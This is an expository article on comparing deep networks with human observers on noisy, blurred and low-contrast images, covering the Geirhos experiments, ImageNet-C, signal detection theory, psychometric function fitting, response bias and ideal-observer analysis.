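# Using human psychophysics to test whether deep networks fail on corrupted images as people do

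## The question and the standard experiment

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on the physical stimulus, for example how much noise can be added to a photograph before people stop recognising the object in it. Deep neural networks now label clean photographs at least as accurately as people do, and researchers use the same kind of measurement to test whether networks still perform like people when noise, blur or low contrast degrades the image. The answer matters to vision scientists, some of whom want to use networks as models of human sight, and to engineers, because fog, motion and bad light degrade the images that real cameras take.

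The question is open because how a network compares with people can depend on which corruptions it trained on. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, to sort photographs into 16 categories such as dog, car and chair. One copy trained on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Its accuracy fell to about chance (6.25%) when it was tested on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness up or down by a random amount. A copy trained on uniform noise beat people on the same test.

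Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise look much alike to people. At first this claim rested on the experimenters' own impression, since they had tested people on uniform noise but never on salt-and-pepper noise. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) later measured people's accuracy under four kinds of noise, including uniform noise and impulse noise (a colour version of salt-and-pepper), and found no significant difference between the four accuracy curves. This doesn't prove that the curves are identical, but it rules out a collapse in human accuracy like the network's.

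### Networks, corruptions and adversarial images

A deep network for image classification computes category scores from pixel values. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines outputs from the previous layer using adjustable connection strengths called weights. The last layer produces one score per category, and a final step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training uses labelled photographs to adjust the weights until the right category tends to get the largest number.

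Most of the networks in this literature trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, trace the rise of these networks to 2012, when AlexNet cut the error rate in the annual ImageNet contest from 25.8% to 16.4%. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses. The best networks now have an error rate below 1% by the same measure.

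Clean photographs tell us little about whether a network works as people do, because almost any competent observer gets almost everything right. Wichmann, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Methods and measurements to compare men against machines*, argued that a harder test, in which accuracy can fall, is more informative. If a network's accuracy then declines as people's does, the case that both use similar features becomes much stronger.

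Corruptions provide that harder test. A corruption is a change to an image, such as noise, blur or lost contrast, that nobody has chosen to fool a particular network. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a tiny change to the pixels that someone has searched for to make a particular network answer wrongly. Wichmann and Geirhos show a photograph of bananas that a ResNet-50 labels as a crocodile after each pixel is changed by at most 1% of the brightness range.

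Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference into two formulas. Let $f$ be the network, $x$ an image from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ its correct label. Robustness to corruptions is an average over a set $C$ of corruptions,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right],$$

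and adversarial robustness is a minimum,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

the lowest accuracy that any added change $\delta$ can produce while its size stays under a small budget $b$.

Average accuracy on noisy images is easy to compare between people and networks, because the experimenter can show both the same images. Adversarial perturbations are harder to compare. The usual search for one needs the network's gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects each output score. Nobody can measure these gradients in a person, whose answers also vary from trial to trial and depend on what came before. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) concluded that no one yet knew how to compare people and machines quantitatively on adversarial images.

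Whether a corruption counts as unseen, meaning absent from a network's training images, depends on the training set. Blur and heavy compression were reasonable choices for networks trained only on ImageNet, but they are poor choices for networks trained on photographs scraped from the web in bulk. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that such collections already contain plenty of blurred and badly compressed pictures. They therefore built six deliberately artificial corruptions, one of which replaces each small tile of the photograph with a different picture of similar colour. People also have prior exposure to some kinds of corruption, having spent their lives looking through rain and dusk, though Geirhos and colleagues note that nobody grows up looking at most of the exact manipulations in these experiments.

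### The experiment, step by step

The 2017 and 2018 papers use the same procedure, and most later work borrows from it. A person sits in a dark room with their head on a chin rest. A small square appears for 300 ms to fix their gaze, followed by a photograph for 200 ms and a patch of random noise for 200 ms. The person then has 1,500 ms to click one of sixteen icons.

Five of the 16 categories are animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five are vehicles (car, truck, boat, bicycle and airplane), and six are household objects (chair, bottle, knife, oven, clock and keyboard). ImageNet's 1,000 labels would make a bad test for people because they include over a hundred breeds of dog, and someone who sees a German shepherd most naturally says "dog". So the experimenters took everyday categories from MS COCO, another image collection. To find the ImageNet labels that belong under each category,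 they used WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. They kept the 16 categories that were unambiguous and had enough photographs.

Forced choice means the person must pick one of the 16 categories and guess when unsure. The network picks from the same list, so both have the same known chance level and neither can gain by not answering. If a person doesn't click in time, the answer is counted as wrong, which happened in about 2% of trials. With free naming, the experimenter would have to decide whether "jug" is close enough to "bottle".

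The short exposure is meant to make human vision more comparable to the networks, which pass information through their layers once, in one direction, while the brain also has many feedback connections. An exposure of 200 ms allows only a single fixation. A noise mask with the frequency content of natural images follows immediately and is meant to cut short the feedback that would otherwise keep refining the percept. The papers claim only that this reduces feedback as far as psychophysics can, and they cite a critic of the underlying argument. The short response window is meant to capture what people perceive before they start reasoning about it.

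No participant sees the same photograph twice in an experiment, so they cannot recognise a noisy image by remembering a clearer version of it. In the uniform-noise experiment, each person saw 1,280 photographs, 160 at each of eight noise strengths, with ten per category at each strength. Five people took part, which is normal in laboratory psychophysics, where researchers prefer many careful trials from a few observers. The twelve experiments of 2018 had 82,880 trials in total.

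A network trained on ImageNet outputs 1,000 numbers, which have to be converted into one of 16 answers. The choice of conversion rule somewhat affects the measured accuracy of a ready-made network. Geirhos and colleagues ignored every label outside the 16 categories, added up the softmax values within each category and took the largest sum as the answer. This favors categories with many labels. Suppose heavy noise leaves the output nearly flat, at 0.001 per label. Dog, with a hundred labels, sums to 0.1, a category with two labels sums to 0.002, and the answer is dog whatever the photograph shows. Li and colleagues average within each category instead, which removes that advantage but favors categories with few labels. If a network puts 0.5 on one breed and nothing on the other 99, dog averages 0.005 and ranks below a two-label category that holds 0.02 in total and so averages 0.01.

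The rule can't be the full explanation, though. The network ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time under strong uniform noise but favoured "dog" or "bird" under a different corruption, so its response bias (a preference for some answers whatever the image shows) changed with the corruption. The ResNet-50 copies trained on noise had only 16 outputs, so they needed no translation.

In the 2017 data, for example, people were right on 80.5% of photographs without noise and 75.1% at a noise width of 0.1, where each pixel moved by up to a tenth of the full brightness range. With this modest amount of noise, the accuracy of VGG-16, a network of that period, fell from 89.9% to 44.0%. The time limit on people may partly explain why the network did better than they did without noise.

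The design is still in use, with changes. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reanalyses the 2018 trials. Shen and colleagues moved the task online, accepting less control in exchange for more participants (7,718). Li and colleagues kept the task in the laboratory but changed most of the categories and showed each image for 2.5 seconds. That is long enough for a person to look around a picture, so their human scores measure something different from recognition at a glance.

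### ImageNet-C, and what its average leaves out

Machine-learning researchers mostly score robustness differently, using benchmarks such as ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five fixed severities. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation. Their protocol discourages training on these corruptions because the aim is to test networks on corruptions they haven't seen.

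For a network $f$ and a corruption $c$, let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the error rate at severity $s$. The score is

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean of the 15 scores is the headline number, mCE. The division is there because some corruptions are harder than others. A standard ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, so it makes roughly three quarters of AlexNet's errors. Much of that gain comes from being better on clean photographs to begin with. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error first, the progress from AlexNet to ResNet all but vanished.

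Averaging accuracy over severities is a good way to rank many networks with little effort, but it hides the severity at which accuracy falls, which is important when comparing networks with people. For example, on fog at severities 1 to 5, one network might score 90, 85, 30, 25 and 20% correct, and another 70, 60, 55, 40 and 25%. Both get the same average score of 50%, but the first drops below half correct between severities 2 and 3, and the second between 3 and 4. A threshold, the corruption strength at which accuracy falls to a stated level such as 50%, distinguishes the two networks and is expressed in units of the corruption itself.

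Fixed severities also leave parts of the range untested. Shen and colleagues rated corrupted images on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (all visual information gone), using a standard formula for perceived image quality. For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions they checked, the five severities covered between 33% and 59% of that scale. ImageNet-C has almost no Gaussian noise images in the milder half. Two networks with nearly equal ImageNet-C accuracy on that noise differed in accuracy when Shen and colleagues tested the whole range, and another pair swapped ranks. Their summary score covers the whole range, but it is still an average (the area under the accuracy curve), so it can hide a sudden drop, as ImageNet-C's score does.

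### Four senses of "match"

Even with good measurements, "the network matches people" can mean several things. In a hypothetical example, a woman called Ana and a network receive the same corrupted photographs.

| Corruption (invented results) | Ana, % correct | Network, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, width 0.35 | 50 | 50 |
| Contrast reduced to 5% | 60 | 90 |
| Blur, 7 pixels | 70 | 40 |
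| Average | 60 | 60 |

People and networks tolerate the same amount of corruption, at least for noise, and both fall to 50% correct at the same noise width. Their averages also match.

The order of difficulty across corruptions differs between Ana and the network. Ana does worst on noise and best on blur, while the network does worst on blur and best on low contrast. Whether blur is harder than noise depends on how much of each is applied, but Ana and the network were tested on the same images, so the different order is a real difference between them.

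*Prediction from one corruption to another* needs a further test. Suppose a researcher knows only that Ana and the network each score 50% on uniform noise, and has to guess their scores on salt-and-pepper noise that degrades the picture about as much. If the finding of Shen and colleagues holds for Ana, 50% should be roughly right for her. If the network learned to cope with uniform noise by training on it, its score may be nearer 6%, as it was for the ResNet-50 copies.

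We can also compare *failures on single images*. Ana and the network each get 80 of 160 photographs right at noise width 0.35. They could be right on the same 80, or the network could fail on every picture Ana recognises. If their successes were independent, they would still both be right on about 40 pictures and both wrong on about 40, so a measure of agreement has to correct for the half they would agree on by chance. Scores pooled over many images can't distinguish these possibilities, a criticism Rajalingham et al. (2018) make of earlier comparisons in *Large scale, high resolution comparison of the core visual object recognition*.

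Complete agreement on single images, across every corruption and strength, would imply the other three kinds of match, because identical right and wrong answers give identical accuracies. The other three kinds of match do not imply agreement on single images. On the artificial corruptions tested by Li and colleagues, the best networks equalled or beat the best people in accuracy, but the index of shared errors between networks and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical errors.

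## Measuring a threshold in a person and in a network

A threshold is a point on an accuracy curve, so any fault in accuracy as a measure also affects the threshold. One fault that matters a lot when comparing people with networks is that two observers can get the same information from an image but score differently because one favours a particular answer. Signal detection theory separates this bias from the observer's ability to tell images apart. It is easiest to follow when there are only two possible answers.

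### Two answers

Suppose an observer sees noisy photographs, half of which contain a dog, and has to say whether each one does. Each photograph produces some evidence for "dog". In a network this could be the dog score, and in a person it is a hypothetical internal quantity. The evidence varies from photograph to photograph, so the dog photographs produce one distribution of evidence and the other photographs produce a second one with a lower mean. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between their means is the sensitivity, d′. Heavier noise reduces d′, so the distributions overlap more.

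Because they overlap, no rule gets every photograph right. The observer sets a criterion and says "dog" whenever the evidence exceeds it. The hit rate $H$ is the share of dog photographs that get a "dog" answer, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of other photographs that get one. A lower criterion raises both rates and a higher one lowers both, but the distance between the distributions stays the same:

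$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution with a fraction $p$ of the distribution below it, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$.

The following three observers all have d′ = 2.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the distributions | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Higher by 1 (reluctant to say "dog") | 50% | 2% | 74% |
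| Lower by 1 (eager to say "dog") | 98% | 50% | 74% |

The first observer's accuracy is ten percentage points higher than that of the other two, though all three are equally good at telling dogs from other things. Someone who saw only the 74% and assumed no bias would calculate a d′ of about 1.3.

A second number, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H)+z(F)]$, measures response bias. It is 0 for the first observer, +1 for the second and −1 for the third. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses both numbers to evaluate models on whether two photographs show the same individual animal, a task on which a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

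Current models do have biases as large as those in the table. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people and models had to tell photographs of faces from AI-generated ones. Claude Opus 4.8 detected 96.2% of the generated portraits but also called 68.2% of the real photographs AI-generated. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.3 and a $c$ of about −1.1. Its average accuracy over the two kinds of picture was 64%, whereas an unbiased observer with the same d′ would reach 74%. Across the models, $c$ ranged from −1.10 to +1.45, while for people in their twenties to sixties it stayed close to 0.

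The formula gives no finite d′ when an observer makes no errors of one kind, since $z(1)$ is infinite. The usual correction adds half a response to the count and one trial to the total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5/11, or 95%, and 160 out of 160 becomes 99.7%. The largest measurable d′ therefore depends on the number of trials, so the measure works best at noise levels where the observer makes some mistakes.

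### Sixteen answers

In the standard model of a choice among 16 categories, the observer has separate evidence for each category and picks the one with the most. The evidence for the category in the photograph comes from a normal distribution with mean d′, and the evidence for each of the other 15 comes from one with mean 0. All the distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

The answer is right when the correct category beats all 15 rivals. If the evidence for the correct category has the value $x$, each rival falls below it with probability $\Phi(x)$, the area of the standard normal distribution below $x$. If the rivals are independent, all 15 fall below it with probability $\Phi(x)^{15}$. Knoblauch, in *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*, the documentation of a program that does this calculation, describes the same product. Averaging over every value that $x$ can take gives the proportion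 correct,

$$P_c = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{15}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. With d′ = 0 the integral comes to 1/16, which is chance.

Nobody can rearrange this integral into a neat formula for d′. Psychologists used to look the answer up in printed tables such as the one by Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d’ for M-alternative forced choice*. Smith (1982), in *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, fitted an approximation to that table, which for $M$ alternatives is

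$$d' \approx \frac{-4+\sqrt{16+25\ln(M-1)}}{3} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M-1)+2}{\ln(M-1)+1}}\;z(P_c).$$

At 50% correct, $z(P_c)$ is 0, so only the first term remains. For $M=16$ that term is $(-4+\sqrt{83.7})/3$, which gives a d′ of about 1.7. The same formula gives a d′ of about 1.0 at 25% correct and about 2.5 at 75%. Smith puts the largest error for 16 alternatives at 0.04.

An observer with a d′ of 1.7 would be right 50% of the time when choosing among 16 categories and 89% of the time when choosing between two. A 50% threshold from a 16-category task therefore represents better performance than a 75% threshold from a two-choice task.

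The formula assumes that all categories are equally easy to detect, that the evidence for one category is independent of the evidence for the others, and that the observer has no preferred answer. Real categories break the first two assumptions. In 2017 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people shown undegraded colour photographs of cats clicked "cat" 77.5% of the time and "dog" 11.7%. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly, each wrong category would have received about 1.4%, so a picture of a cat seems to provide evidence for "dog" as well. Cats were also harder than most categories, since people averaged above 90% over all 16 on full-contrast greyscale photographs.

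Observers differ in how far they break the third assumption, and networks under noise break it badly, as the "bottle" answers below show. Statisticians have extended the model to observers with preferences, for example in *On a signal detection approach to m-alternative forced choice with bias* (2014), but the extended model requires estimating more quantities from the same trials. Studies of corrupted photographs mostly report percent correct, not d′. The figure of 1.7 is best read as a conversion for an idealised observer.

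### Fitting the curve

Percent correct at one noise level doesn't give a threshold. For that we need the psychometric function, the curve that relates accuracy to the strength of the corruption. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, describe it with four parameters. Their version rises with the strength of a signal. For noise, which makes the task harder as it grows, the curve has to fall, and with a Weibull function (a common choice of S-shape) it becomes

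$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,e^{-(x/\alpha)^{\beta}}.$$

The guess rate $\gamma$ is the accuracy that remains when noise hides the image completely, here 1/16. The lapse rate $\lambda$ is the error rate without noise, for instance from blinks. The location $\alpha$ is the noise width at which the curve has dropped 63% of the way from top to bottom. The slope parameter $\beta$ sets how abruptly the curve drops.

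Here are invented results for one observer, with 200 trials at each width of uniform noise.

| Noise width | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 200 | 193 | 179 | 155 | 113 | 78 | 34 | 14 |
| Percent correct | 96.5 | 89.5 | 77.5 | 56.5 | 39.0 | 17.0 | 7.0 |
| Fitted curve, % | 96 | 91 | 76 | 57 | 39 | 16 | 8 |

The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood: try different parameter values and keep the ones that make the observed results most probable. If the observer gets $k_i$ of $n_i$ trials right at width $x_i$, the quantity to maximise is

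$$\sum_i \Big[k_i \ln \psi(x_i) + (n_i-k_i)\ln\big(1-\psi(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

With $\gamma$ fixed at 1/16, a computer search on these data ends near $\alpha=0.40$, $\beta=2.0$ and $\lambda=0.04$. Setting $\psi(x)=0.5$ and solving for $x$ gives the threshold:

$$x_{50} = \alpha\left[\ln\frac{1-\gamma-\lambda}{0.5-\gamma}\right]^{1/\beta} = 0.40\left[\ln\frac{0.8975}{0.4375}\right]^{1/2} \approx 0.34.$$

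The standard error is about 0.01. A straight line between the points at 0.3 and 0.4 would have worked nearly as well here, since it crosses 50% at 0.337. Geirhos and colleagues found their 50% points this way in 2017, using the two nearest measurements. The fitted curve uses all the trials and also yields a slope, but it can go wrong in ways that a straight line can't.

The lapse rate $\lambda$ is the main source of difficulty. Wichmann and Hill give the example of an observer in a two-choice task who makes no errors at the easiest level until the fiftieth and last trial there, when a blink leads to a wrong guess. If $\lambda$ is fixed at 0, this one error cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because a shallower curve makes an error on such an easy trial more probable. If $\lambda$ can vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope hardly changes (1.062). According to the documentation of the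 Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, letting the lapse rate vary only makes sense if the experiment included enough easy trials to measure it.

In object recognition, $\lambda$ has a broader meaning. People scored 80.5% without added noise in 2017, which would mean a $\lambda$ of about 0.2, more than three times the limit that Wichmann and Hill allow. Blinking can't explain most of these errors. The experimenters had reduced the contrast to 30%, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and some photographs are hard to recognise. $\lambda$ then depends on which clean pictures the observer fails to recognise, and that differs between observers.

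Accuracy on noise-free photographs affects the threshold. AlexNet was right on 70.0% of the same noise-free photographs and VGG-16 on 89.9%, so AlexNet had to lose only 20 points to reach 50%, while VGG-16 had to lose 40. Wichmann and Hill instead define the threshold as the point halfway between the top and bottom of the observer's own curve, which would be 38% correct for AlexNet, 43% for people and 48% for VGG-16. The 50% threshold is better for comparing how many objects each observer recognises in a given amount of noise, while the halfway point is better for measuring how much the noise reduces accuracy, because it removes differences that existed before any noise was added.

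### Choosing the noise levels

The invented experiment used seven noise levels chosen in advance, a procedure psychologists call the method of constant stimuli. This method measures the whole curve, but many trials use levels at which the observer is nearly always right or nearly always guessing, and those trials provide little information about the threshold.

An adaptive staircase sets the noise level for each trial based on the answers so far. In a simple version, the noise gets one step stronger after two correct answers in a row and one step weaker after any wrong answer. The level settles where a step up and a step down are equally likely. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, this happens when $p^2 = 0.5$, at about 71% correct. Other rules settle at other accuracies.

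More elaborate methods calculate after every answer where the threshold probably lies and test there next. Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019) used one such method, QUEST, in *Learning to Observe* to measure how far the brightness of an object in a photograph must change before people notice. They needed two thresholds, one for brightening and one for darkening, for each of 300 photographs. Each of their 120 participants judged 15 photographs, with at least 20 variations of each. Testing seven fixed levels with 200 trials each would have required far too many trials.

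Kuss et al. (2005) advise against using the trials of an adaptive run to estimate the complete curve, because the method placed them to find a single point. An experimenter who wants the slope or the lapse rate also needs trials at other stimulus levels.

Constant levels have been the natural choice for comparing people with networks. A network can quickly process thousands of images at every level, so a staircase is unnecessary. Constant levels also give people and networks the same conditions. Geirhos and colleagues mixed all noise levels in random order. They note that this may have slightly lowered people's scores, because people tend to do better when trials of the same difficulty are grouped. The order does not affect a standard network with fixed weights.

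### What varies when the observer is a network

A person who sees the same faint image twice may give different answers. Part of this variation comes from inside the observer, and psychologists call this part internal noise. A standard network usually has none, because it does the same arithmetic on the same pixels and gives the same answer each time.

Yet networks also produce smooth psychometric functions. Suppose each of four photographs has its own fixed pattern of noise, which is gradually turned up, and the network names the first photograph correctly up to a noise width of 0.1, the second up to 0.2, the third up to 0.3 and the fourth up to 0.4. Its accuracy on each photograph drops from 100% to 0 in one step, but its average accuracy over the four declines gradually. In practice, a network's answer may also flip back and forth as the noise grows. The network's slope reflects how much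 the photographs and noise patterns differ in difficulty. A person's slope reflects both those differences and internal noise, so a person and a network can have the same slope for different reasons. The usual experiments can't separate the two influences in people because no one sees the same photograph twice.

The bell curves of signal detection theory need the same reinterpretation. In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, Reith and Wandell (2019) trained a ResNet-18 to say whether a known pattern, such as a striped grating, was present in simulated camera images. Within each class, the test images differed only in the random arrival of photons. This randomness alone produced the hits and false alarms from which they calculated d′, and they defined the threshold as the contrast at which d′ reached 1.5. But they trained a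 new network for each contrast level, so their curve combines the scores of many specialized networks, whereas a person or a network trained once on ImageNet is a single system tested at every level.

The choice of images also affects error bars. Geirhos and colleagues ran each network seven times on different sets of photographs, each as large as the set one person saw, and plotted the range of the seven accuracies. For people, they plotted the range across participants. The network's error bars therefore show only variation between sets of photographs, while people's also include differences between individuals. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) simulates 100 participants with a network that judges which of two scatterplots shows the stronger correlation. It fits a Weibull curve to each simulated participant, as one would for a real one, but a single network can't reproduce the differences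 among 100 people.

Retraining a network comes closer to testing another individual. Reith and Wandell repeated some experiments five times with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights, training images and test images, and reported the spread of the results.

### When the answer is always "bottle"

Bias was one of the clearest differences between people and networks in the 2018 experiments. As the signal got weaker, people kept spreading their answers roughly evenly over the 16 categories, while all three ordinary networks tested increasingly favoured a few. ResNet-152, for example, favoured "bottle" under strong uniform noise.

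Geirhos and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the answers,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that went to category $i$. (This $H$ is not the hit rate.) Entropy is 4 bits if all 16 answers are equally frequent and 0 if the observer only ever gives one. In the 2017 data AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.3% of the photographs at a noise width of 0.35. Even if its other answers were spread evenly, its entropy was at most 0.7 bits. GoogLeNet said "bottle" for 85.7% and VGG-16 said "dog" for 62.5%. For people, the experimenters calculated entropy person by person and then averaged. Otherwise someone who favours "cat" and someone who favours "dog" would partly cancel out and look less biased than they are.

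Entropy is a limited measure of bias because it does not measure whether the answers are right, and it would also fall if an observer mistook every animal for a dog. But an observer that labels nine in ten pictures "bottle", on a test with equal numbers of each category, is clearly biased.

When an image contained no usable information, the categories the networks favoured did not match the category frequencies in ImageNet, so the networks were not making the sensible choice of guessing whichever category was most frequent in training. Under uniform noise, the softmax outputs of all three 2018 networks grew more confident again at some of the higher noise levels. Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a network may treat noise as part of the object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object, but their experiments did not test this explanation.

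If a network's bias toward one answer grows with the noise, its accuracy will fall to 50% at a weaker noise than that of an unbiased network with the same sensitivity. In the 16-category model, an unbiased observer with a d′ of 2.5 gets 75% right. Adding a constant of 2 to its evidence for "bottle" on every trial lowers accuracy to 59%. A constant of 3 lowers it to 38%, and 63% of all answers are then "bottle". The observer's d′ is still 2.5, but converting the 38% with the unbiased formula would give about 1.4. The biased network's 50% threshold is likewise too low as a measure of what it can tell apart, though still correct as a measure of how often it is right.

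It is hard to say how much of the real gap between people and networks comes from this bias. Bias matters most near 50% accuracy. The extreme cases matter least, since accuracy is already near the floor when every answer is "bottle". There is some evidence of bias near 50%. Geirhos and colleagues compared which categories people and networks confused when both were right about 46% of the time, and the patterns differed substantially, although they had been very similar on easy images. But bias can't explain the whole gap. In the model, an observer that gives its favourite answer 63% of the time can still be right on 38% of the photographs. VGG-16 gave "dog" 63% of the time at a width of 0.35, but its accuracy had already dropped to about 17% at roughly half that width, so it must have lost sensitivity as well.

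Geirhos and colleagues tried to make a ResNet-50 spread its answers more evenly across categories. They flattened its softmax probabilities, so that unlikely categories came up more often, and drew each answer at random from them. Once its answers were as evenly spread as people's at a noise width of 0.1, its accuracy was below 10%, while people scored 75%. This shows that random answers don't help, but it doesn't rule out hidden sensitivity in the network. In the model, subtracting the constant added to "bottle" would remove the bias and leave the rest of the evidence intact, whereas drawing answers at random adds noise to that evidence.

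Training on noisy images removed the bias. The trained networks spread their answers almost as evenly as people did, with close to 4 bits of entropy, even at noise levels where the networks were often wrong. If such a network has a better threshold than an ordinary one, part of the improvement may be that it no longer gives one answer too often.

With two categories, the curve can separate bias from sensitivity. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) uses synthetic pictures that change gradually from a rabbit into an elephant. An unbiased observer should give each answer half the time at the middle of this range, so a 50% point elsewhere shows a bias toward one animal. The steepness of the curve at the 50% point shows the observer's sensitivity. In the 16-category task, by contrast, the point of 50% correct is supposed to measure robustness.

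### Noticing noise and recognising an object through it

All the noise thresholds so far have been recognition thresholds, the most noise an observer can tolerate and still name the object. Psychologists also measure detection thresholds, the least noise an observer can notice. The noise in a grainy photograph can fall between the two, so that we see the grain but still recognise the face. A higher recognition threshold means that an observer is more robust to noise, while a lower detection threshold means that an observer is more sensitive to it.

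*Human Perception in Computer Vision* (Dekel, 2017) used detection thresholds that Alam and colleagues had measured for 1,080 partly overlapping images. They showed people a noisy image together with two noiseless copies, and the threshold was the noise level at which people picked out the noisy one 75% of the time. It is expressed in decibels as $20\log_{10}(\sigma/T)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $T$ is the mean pixel value in the area where the noise was added. A standard deviation of a tenth of the mean gives −20 dB, and a hundredth gives −40 dB. On this scale, the invented recognition threshold of 0.34 would be about −7 dB in a photograph of average brightness.

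The detection threshold depends on the picture, because a busy texture hides noise better than a clear sky. Dekel asked whether a network trained only to name objects reacts to noise in the same places as people do. He measured how much the network's internal activity changed, on average, when noise was added to an image. He compared this change with people's thresholds, without giving the network a detection task. People tended to notice weak noise in images where noise changed VGG-19's activity a lot. The changes explained about 60% of the variation in human thresholds, as much as a detailed model of human vision with dozens of measured parameters. A simple measure of image contrast explained 27%, and agreement between people set a practical ceiling of 84%. The network's middle layers predicted the thresholds best.

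That is a real similarity between network and human vision, but it concerns only the visibility of noise. A network can respond to noise in the same pictures where people notice it and still be much worse than people at recognising the objects in them. VGG-19 was one of the three networks that people beat at recognising objects in uniform noise in 2018.

Response bias can also distort detection thresholds in yes-or-no tests. The three-image test largely avoids this problem because the person has to pick one of the pictures and can't say "yes, I see noise" every time. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses yes-or-no answers to measure how faint a striped pattern can be before models stop reporting it. It defines the threshold as the contrast at which a model says yes half the time. The fitted curve is $1-e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}$, where $c$ is the contrast. The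 curve starts at zero, so it has no term for a model that says yes to a blank image. A model more inclined to say yes would therefore get a lower threshold and appear more sensitive. Adding blank images and counting false alarms would show whether a low threshold reflects sensitivity or bias.

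## Comparing thresholds across noises with ideal observers and efficiency

A recognition threshold is measured in the units of whatever degrades the image. Suppose a woman can recognise letters until the noise has twice their contrast, or until their parts are randomly shifted by 0.2 degrees of visual angle. We can't tell from these thresholds whether she copes better with noise or with displacement, because contrast and visual angle have no common scale.

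Measuring two noises in the same unit doesn't make their thresholds comparable, because equal amounts of the two can destroy different amounts of information. Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995), in *Human efficiency for recognizing 3D objects in luminance noise*, point out that a contrast threshold may be poor because the observer used the information in the image badly or because the image contained little information. To tell which, we need to know how well the best possible observer would do with the same images.

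### Template matching in white noise

An ideal observer is a calculation that uses all the information in the stimulus. It starts from the possible signals and the statistics of the noise, and gives the answer that is most likely to be right. White noise is the easiest case. Suppose each image shows one of several known letters, all equally frequent, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ drawn separately for each pixel. If letter $j$ has the value $s_{ji}$ at pixel $i$, the probability of getting the image $g$ from that letter is proportional to

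$$\exp\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (g_i-s_{ji})^2\Big].$$

The most probable letter is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the image. When we expand the square, the term $\sum_i g_i^2$ is the same for every letter and drops out. The rule becomes: choose the letter with the largest value of

$$\sum_i g_i s_{ji}-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i s_{ji}^2.$$

This is template matching, in which the observer multiplies the image, pixel by pixel, by a stored copy of each letter and adds up the products. The second term corrects for some letters having more ink than others.

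For example, take two four-pixel "letters", A = (1, 1, −1, −1) and B = (1, −1, 1, −1), and the noisy image (0.6, 1.4, 0.5, −0.9). Multiplying the image by each letter pixel by pixel and adding the products gives 2.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The two letters have equal energy (their squared pixel values each sum to 4), so the answer is A, even though the third pixel is closer to B's value than to A's.

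Adding over pixels makes a faint pattern easier to detect. If a pattern raises the contrast of 100 pixels by 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, each pixel alone gives a sensitivity (d′) of only 0.2 for detecting the pattern. The whole template gives a d′ of 2, because the summed signal grows with the number of pixels and the summed noise only with its square root. In general, the ideal observer's d′ for detecting a known pattern is $\sqrt{E/N}$, a result that *Contrast discrimination in noise* (1987) also uses. $E$ is the signal's energy, which is its squared contrast summed over its area, and $N$ is the noise's power density, which is its squared contrast times the area of one noise pixel.

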